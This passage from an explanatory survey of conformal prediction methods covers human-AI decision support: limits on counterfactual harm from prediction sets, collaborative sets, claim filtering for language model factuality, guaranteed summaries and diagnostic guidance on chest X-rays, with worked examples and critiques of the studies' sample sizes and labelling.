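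The search found a more accurate threshold than the 2023 method based on people's confusions did. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because the search also works when the assumption is false. When the researchers shuffled right and wrong answers between sets on every photograph, the chosen threshold was only 3.8% less accurate than the best.

### Turning harm into a monotone loss

A system that raises average accuracy can still turn some right answers into wrong ones. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define counterfactual harm as a case where the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Their method limits how often this happens, using only answers that people gave without the system.

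1. For each calibration case, record the true label and the person's answer alone.
2. Treat working alone as choosing from a set with all the labels. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a person who was right alone would also be right with any set that contains the true label.
3. Harm therefore occurs exactly when the person was right alone and the set lacks the true label. Let the loss be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.
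4. Raising λ only adds labels. Once the true label enters the set, the loss is 0 and stays there, so it is monotone. When the set contains every label, nobody is harmed.
5. Apply conformal risk control, which chooses the smallest λ for which the number of harmed calibration cases plus one is at most α(n + 1).

The theorem for monotone losses then implies that the average frequency of harm is at most α. Nobody has to use the system before it is calibrated, which matters if using it could injure someone.

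An ordinary coverage guarantee of 1 − α also limits harm to α under the same assumption, because harm occurs only when the set omits the correct label. But the guarantee also restricts omissions in cases the person would have got wrong anyway, so it can require larger sets than are needed to limit harm.

### An example with ten cases

Suppose a person has labelled ten calibration images alone. The set always contains the model's top label, and other labels enter as λ rises.

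| Case | Person alone | True label enters the set at |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | λ = 0 |
| 5–6 | wrong | λ = 0 |
| 7 | right | λ = 0.60 |
| 8 | right | λ = 0.75 |
| 9 | right | λ = 0.90 |
| 10 | wrong | λ = 0.85 |

With α = 0.2, the number of harmed cases plus one may be at most 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, so the rule allows one harmed case. At λ = 0.60, two cases are harmed, since the sets for cases 8 and 9 still lack the true label. At λ = 0.75, only case 9 is harmed. Case 10 also lacks its true label, but it doesn't count as harmed because the person's answer was wrong. The rule therefore chooses 0.75, while a rule for plain coverage would count both omissions and choose 0.85.

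If the sets for cases 5 and 6 contain only the true label, the person now gets both right. The number of correct answers rises from seven to eight, although the system has forced an error in case 9. With α = 0.1, the rule allows no harm and gives λ = 0.90. But with the larger sets, the person might get cases 5 and 6 wrong again.

The limit applies to all cases, including those the person would have got wrong alone. If people are right 76% of the time alone, harm in 5% of all cases means the system makes them wrong in 6.6% of the cases they would have got right.

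### What the weaker assumption can guarantee

In the example, someone who was right alone might still choose wrongly from a smaller set containing the true label. Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out, but interventional monotonicity doesn't, because other people's gains can hide such losses in the average. Under the weaker assumption, Straitouri and colleagues can prove only a range:

P(right alone, label missing) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone, label missing) + P(wrong alone, label in set)

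The last term rises with λ, so the upper limit isn't monotone. They therefore divide α between the two terms. One part gives the smallest acceptable λ and the other gives the largest. Any λ between the two is safe, but such a λ may not exist.

In the ten cases, the range at λ = 0.75 is 10% to 30%. Even when the set contains every label and the system can't do any harm, the upper limit equals the share of cases that people get wrong without the system. For one classifier in the study, the upper limit was about 23% at every threshold, so the weaker assumption was not enough to guarantee harm of at most 5%. A useful guarantee for that classifier requires the stronger assumption, which no experiment can test.

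### Accuracy against harm

Straitouri and colleagues tested the harm limit on distorted photographs that 145 people had labelled on their own. They used five classifiers and repeated each test with 50 random splits, calibrating on 10% of the photographs. Any threshold that removed labels caused some harm. The chosen thresholds usually kept harm within the limit, but the method rejected many acceptable thresholds because the calibration sets were small.

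On the most distorted photographs, which people alone labelled correctly 77% of the time, the most accurate thresholds came close to meeting a harm limit of 1% but did not. Thresholds near the limit were accepted more often when the calibration set was larger. On easier photographs, which people alone labelled correctly 86–90% of the time, there was almost no conflict between raising accuracy and limiting harm.

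The researchers repeated the test with the answers from the 2,751 participants, so the accuracies came from people who had actually used the sets. They found the same trade-off. But in both tests, they calculated harm using only the formula and people's answers, so neither test could show whether the assumption behind the formula is true.

### When the person proposes a set first

A system can also take the person's opinion into account before it removes anything. In Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person submits a set of plausible labels. The algorithm removes some of these and adds others, with a separate guarantee for each step:

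P( final set lacks the label | person's set had it ) ≤ ε

P( final set contains the label | person's set lacked it ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here harm means removing the true label from the person's set, regardless of the final answer. The guarantees therefore need no assumption about how people choose from a set.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting both conditions use two thresholds on the labels' probabilities. The algorithm keeps a label the person proposed if its probability passes one threshold, and adds a label the person left out if its probability passes the other. To find the thresholds, it divides the calibration cases by whether the person's set contained the true label and runs split conformal prediction on each group.

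Suppose the person's sets contain the true label 80% of the time. If the algorithm keeps it in 95% of those cases and adds it in 70% of the others, the final coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. Noorani and colleagues used these rates for heavily distorted photographs. (Their table labels the 70% as δ, but the measured coverage fits only if the 70% is 1 − δ.) For less distorted photographs, they used 99% and 80%.

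| Distortion | Person's sets: coverage and labels | Final sets: coverage and labels | Labels if the model works alone at similar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80.1%, 2 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 1.65 |
| Heavy | 72.5%, 1 | 88.2%, 1.36 | 1.48 |
| Lower | 96.1%, 2 | 98.3%, 1.77 | 2.10 |
| Lower | 92.6%, 1 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 2.27 |

With heavy distortion, the person's input saves only about one label in every six to eight photographs compared with the model alone. The input helps more when the person is good at the task. No participant submitted a set. The researchers built each human set from the labels that several people chose most often for a photograph, so it represents a small crowd rather than one person. In a medical test, the patient records were synthetic and the "human" sets came from a rule-based diagnostic system.

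In practice, people might start proposing longer lists once they learn that the algorithm shortens them. The calibration cases would then no longer resemble new ones. An online version therefore adjusts the thresholds after each case, as Feldman and colleagues do for a single threshold. Each case changes only its own group's threshold, so both long-run guarantees hold only if cases from both groups keep occurring.

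### Do people give up a right answer?

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* extends this design to a conversation and tests it on people. Users can decide what counts as harm, such as whether the algorithm must keep every answer they proposed or only their latest ones. In the experiment, 50 participants counted shapes in cluttered images in a total of 1,000 interactions. They saw each image for one second and proposed three consecutive numbers. After seeing the AI's set and the image again, they could revise their proposal. They then saw a second AI set and gave a final answer, again three numbers of their own choice.

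In the version with a 5% harm limit, people who began with the right number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out, and 5.1% of the time when the set included it. A set can therefore lead people to give up a right answer even if they are free to ignore the set, although most kept theirs. In the version with a 30% limit, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the set included it, and 6.4% of the time when it didn't.

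Some of these differences may come from the images, since both people and the AI are more likely to be wrong on hard ones. Comparing the versions gives better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to them. People with the 30% harm limit abandoned right answers more often than those with the 5% limit, but each version had only about 17 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

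### Several experts

With several experts, a set can remove a right answer by excluding the person who gave it. In Paat and Shen's simulated method, each expert first answers alone, and the algorithm ignores those whose answers lie outside the set. It then finds the label in the set that best explains the remaining answers, given how often each expert confuses labels. The experts whose answers support that label choose again from the set, and the majority decides. If the set lacks the true label, the algorithm excludes every expert who was right from this vote.

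Paat and Shen avoid most such cases by using sets with nearly 100% coverage. With 1,000 calibration photographs, their threshold is the largest calibration score. In a simulation with photographs in ten categories, a majority vote of five experts reached 98.1–98.5% accuracy, compared with 96.6–97.7% for one expert using the 2023 design. The simulation treats the experts' errors as independent. If the experts all find the same photographs confusing, the vote would correct fewer errors.

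Asking five people about each case is also expensive. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) instead uses the set to send an ambiguous case to the most suitable expert. On two datasets of expert answers, this method was at least as accurate as trained routing systems in some tests with little data, and needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

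## Checking what a language model says: answer sets and filtered claims

In the experiments described so far, people chose from a fixed list of labels. A language model can answer in any words, and a long response may mix true statements with false ones. Calibration can still help decide how many short answers to show, or which statements in a long response are doubtful enough to remove.

### Several answers to one question

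Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with accepted answers. For each question, a search model retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages, and a second model extracted several hundred short candidate answers from them. The prediction set contained the candidates with high enough scores.

The loss is one minus the best F1 score of any candidate in the set, so it never rises as the set grows. The F1 score is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the candidate's words that appear in an accepted answer and r is the share of that answer's words that appear in the candidate. With 2,500 questions for calibration, 1,110 for testing and a target of 0.3, the mean risk was 0.2996.

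A good answer and a wrong one can both have a loss of about 0.3. If the accepted answer is "Theodore Roosevelt" and the best candidate is "Roosevelt", p is 1, r is 1/2 and the loss is 0.33. If the accepted answer is "4 July 1976" and the best candidate is "4 July 1977", the loss is also 0.33. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose 0.3 because it typically gave nearly correct answers. But the target limits only the average loss, so some questions may get no good answer.

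Wrong candidates in the set don't affect the loss, and the reader still has to work out which candidate is best. The set also can't contain an answer that is missing from the retrieved passages, just as reviewers can't find a relevant document they never see.

### Removing doubtful claims

A list of alternatives is less useful when the response is a whole paragraph. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead shorten a single response until it is probably correct, a method they call conformal factuality.

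1. Collect n calibration responses and split each into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a score that is higher when the claim seems more likely to be true.
3. Check every claim against a reference. For each response, record the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there is none.
4. Sort these n numbers and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
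5. From a new response, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and join the rest into a text.

With probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is supported. This follows from applying the ranking argument for split conformal prediction to the highest score of any unsupported claim in each response.

Suppose nine calibration responses give the numbers 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.83. With α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.64. A model then writes five claims about Marie Curie.

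| Claim | Score | Supported | Kept at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist and chemist | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| She won the chemistry prize in 1910 | 0.57 | no (it was 1911) | no |
| She died in France | 0.49 | yes | no |

The filter removes the false claim and a true one. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.83, and the filter also removes the claim about the two Nobel Prizes. With α = 0.05, nine calibration responses are too few, so the filter removes every claim. An empty response satisfies the guarantee because it contains no unsupported claims.

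Here a smaller set of claims is safer, as with the false discovery rate (FDR). The loss is 1 if any remaining claim is unsupported and 0 otherwise. Unlike the FDR, it is monotone, because removing a claim can't make another one unsupported. Mohri and Hashimoto also consider a weaker requirement, that at least a given share of the remaining claims be supported. This share can fall when the filter removes a supported claim, so they accept a threshold only if every stricter one also meets the requirement, which is the worst-value repair described for tumour outlines. They found that the weaker requirement kept few additional claims.

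The guarantee also assumes that the final text has exactly the same meaning as the remaining claims. For example, if a response includes the claims that a drug is safe for adults and that pregnant women should avoid it, removing the second claim could make the first misleading.

### How much of a response survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4, with 50 prompts each for biographies, Natural Questions and mathematics problems. The best method for scoring claims asked GPT-4 for five more responses to the same prompt and counted how many supported each claim. Without filtering, about a quarter of the biographies were free of unsupported claims. The filter raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For Natural Questions and mathematics, about three quarters of the responses were already correct. The filter raised this share by about 15 percentage points,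 removing about a quarter of the claims for Natural Questions and about a tenth for mathematics.

A shortened response can be useful to the person checking it, even if it is incomplete. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to simplify three powers and add them, and it got one power wrong. The filter removed that step, leaving the reader with one power to work out.

The repeated tests of the guarantee had only 25 responses for calibration. If the responses are independent draws and α is 0.2, the true success rate of a threshold calibrated on them has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so a user who calibrates once could easily get 72% instead of 80%.

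A later experiment with smaller models kept much less. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, such as biographies, films and landmarks. At a target of 80%, the ordinary filter removed about 82% of the correct claims by Mistral 7B and 81% of those by Gemma 3 12B, leaving about four or five claims per text. The filter's scores, which came from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, evidently did not separate true claims from false ones well.

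The single threshold also worked better for some topics than others. For Gemma, every remaining claim was correct in 88% of texts about films but only 65% of texts about artworks. Rubashevskii and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate, from the prompt alone, the threshold that similar prompts need. They divide the claims' scores by this estimate and calibrate a common threshold on separate data. The overall guarantee holds even if the estimates are bad. With this method, all eight categories came within about 2.3 percentage points of the target, and the filter removed about 81% of the correct claims, as before. However, the results varied more from one random split to another.

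### When most responses are empty

Some questions require facts from several documents, so a system may search several times, using what it has found to decide what to look for next. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the filter to such a system, which searched up to three times. They used two models and 60 questions from each of three collections, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

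Without filtering, 56–76% of the responses were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this share to 96–97%, but largely because it left most responses empty.

| Model and questions, 95% target | Responses not empty | Claims kept | Fully supported, among responses not empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
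| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a reader would get an answer to about one question in ten, and 28% of these answers would contain an unsupported claim. This rate is no better than that of some of the unfiltered responses. As with the protein searches, including empty results makes the overall error rate lower than the rate among the results people receive.

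The small calibration set is part of the reason. With 30 calibration responses and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 31, rounded up to 30, so the threshold is the largest of the 30 numbers. A single high-scoring false claim in the calibration set can therefore cause the filter to remove every claim from most later responses. The scores are probably another reason. They measure how closely a claim resembles a retrieved passage in meaning, and a claim with the wrong year resembles the passage almost as closely as one with the right year.

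At a target of 90%, the systems kept 20–60% of the claims and gave a non-empty response to 32–78% of the questions. The filter would need to remove less from a stronger model's responses, and almost nothing if 95% of them were fully supported before filtering.

### New models and convincing errors

The calibration responses have to resemble the new ones, and changing the model is enough to break this condition. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer from a supplied reference text, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Three small open models responded to biography prompts, mathematics problems and Natural Questions. The researchers calibrated the filter either on 50 responses by the same model or on the 50 GPT-4 responses that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled.

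With the GPT-4 responses, the share of fully supported responses often fell below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods avoided the drop with Qwen3-4B, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did not avoid it consistently with the other two models.

This test changed more than the model. GPT-4 had answered without reference texts, and humans had labelled its claims, whereas another model labelled the new ones. The results therefore don't show how much harm changing the model does by itself. Either way, the advice to users is to recalibrate after changing any part of the system.

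In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. They used only false claims that a model classified as ones it could have written itself. The share of fully supported responses dropped sharply, in mathematics even at 10%, because errors compound across claims. As a rough calculation, if the filter keeps eight claims, and each has a 10% chance of being a false one it can't detect, all eight are true only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time.

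Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration responses restored the target, but the filter then left many more responses empty. Adding too few left the result well below the target. The false claims were designed to be convincing, so ordinary errors may be easier to detect. But a user who expects deliberate misinformation in the source texts can't rely on a filter calibrated on texts without it.

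Larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims. For biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement did at least as well as much larger language models. The filter has to score every claim in every response, so using the small model takes much less computation.

### Whose verdict the guarantee covers

Someone has to decide whether each claim in the calibration data is supported. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. The three 2026 studies mostly used language models as judges. The guarantee then limits how often the judge would object to a response, not how often a response contains an error.

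Small errors by the judge add up over a whole response. Suppose the judge would approve 90% of the filtered responses, each response has five claims, and 2% of the approved claims are unsupported. If these errors are independent, only 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the approved responses are fully supported, so the true success rate may be as low as 81%. A judge that is too strict makes the responses safer than promised but causes the filter to remove more true claims.

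Chen and colleagues compared their judge, gpt-5-nano, with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model's judgments matched the students' on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students' judgments matched each other's on 73.0%. They conclude that the model performs on par with a human annotator. That conclusion is fair, but each pair of judges disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, so a guarantee that 95% of responses are fully supported depends heavily on who judges the claims.

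Rubashevskii and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human labels on 40 claims and found an F1 score of 0.898. Most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as wrong, which is the safer kind of error. But 40 claims are too few to measure how often GPT-4o accepts a false one.

Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the responses and to judge the claims, and report no comparison with human labels. They gave the judge a reference answer and the retrieved passages, which helps, but it may still repeat a misreading it made when writing the response. The calibration would then count the error as a supported claim. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) limits the FDR of facts taken from drug labels and radiology reports, and warns that its judge, GPT-5-mini, may have introduced systematic biases into the labels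 it assigned.

Combining model and human labels would be safer. The method of Einbinder and colleagues, described for polyps, could use a model's verdicts on many responses and correct them with human verdicts on a few. The guarantee would then apply to the risk as measured by human verdicts.

### Summaries that keep the important sentences

A doctor who reads a summary instead of the full notes needs to know what it leaves out. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) build summaries from sentences copied word for word from the document. A model scores each sentence for importance, and the summary keeps those that reach a cut-off. With probability at least 1 − α, the summary contains at least a share β of the important sentences.

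For each calibration document, the method finds the highest cut-off that still keeps at least a share β of the important sentences. If a document's five important sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.8, the summary must keep four of them, so the cut-off is 0.4. With 100 calibration documents and α = 0.1, the method uses the tenth smallest of these cut-offs for new documents. On average over calibration sets, at least 90% of new summaries will keep at least 80% of the important sentences.

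How much reading this saves depends on the document. In transcripts of company earnings calls, experts marked only 10% of the sentences as important, so a summary that keeps them all could leave out at most 90%. In conversations between doctors and patients, GPT-4o mini marked 81% as important, so a summary could leave out at most 19%. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and an administrator may consider different sentences important, and that each can calibrate a cut-off on their own labels. They also had a language model rewrite the selected sentences to read more smoothly, but the guarantee doesn't cover what the model drops or changes.

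Medical summaries written by a language model can contain invented statements and omissions. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags sentences likely to be invented and shows the reviewer source material that the summary may have missed. The system uses conformal risk control for the flags and Learn then Test for the omissions. Across five tasks, the average error rates stayed at or below their targets. Flagged sentences stay in the draft for the reviewer to judge, so useful drafts aren't discarded as they would be if the system rejected whole documents. In a preliminary study, reviewers who used the system caught more omissions without spending more time.

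### Guidance on a set of diagnoses

A language model can also help a doctor examine the members of a prediction set. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfGuide, a system that does this for chest X-rays. A classifier scores 14 possible findings, and conformal risk control determines which ones to include, with a cap on the false negative rate. A second model, MedGemma, then writes reasons for and against each included finding. The doctor reads these reasons and makes the decision.

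The cap was 45%, so the system could leave out almost half of an image's findings on average. At a target of 10%, the sets would have contained nearly 12 of the 14 findings and hardly narrowed the doctor's task. Banerjee and colleagues chose 45% because the measured risk was stable around that value. This makes the result less sensitive to small changes in α, but the choice wasn't based on how many misses a hospital can accept. They calibrated on 202 images and tested on 500, where the FNR was 43% and the sets contained about seven findings.

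Much of the 43% comes from the label "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, which were present in 261 images but included in the sets for only 33 of them. "No finding" is also one of the 14 labels. Without these two labels, the sets contained about 79% of the findings in the test images. The classifier's scores for different findings are apparently not comparable, so a separate threshold for each finding would probably work better than a single threshold for all.

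The main test used two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, to simulate doctors. They could reject findings in the set but could not add findings missing from it. Only about 25% of the findings in the sets were correct. The table shows how the guidance changed the simulated doctors' decisions, with recall measured over all findings in the images.

| Simulated doctor | Precision without guidance | Precision with guidance | Recall without guidance | Recall with guidance |
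|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.8% | 44.3% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 41.1% | 62.6% | 60.6% |

The guidance mostly helped the two simulated doctors reject false findings, but it failed for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which can be an emergency. The sets included pneumothorax for 8 of the 9 images that showed it, and wrongly for about 300 others. With guidance, both doctors rejected all 8 correct findings, though Qwen had accepted two of them without guidance. The cap on the false negative rate does not cover these mistaken rejections.

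Two clinicians also tried the system, making 15 decisions each, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that reliable conclusions require a much larger study. That study should let doctors add findings from outside the set, because with a cap of 45%, the findings the set leaves out may matter more than better arguments about the ones it includes.
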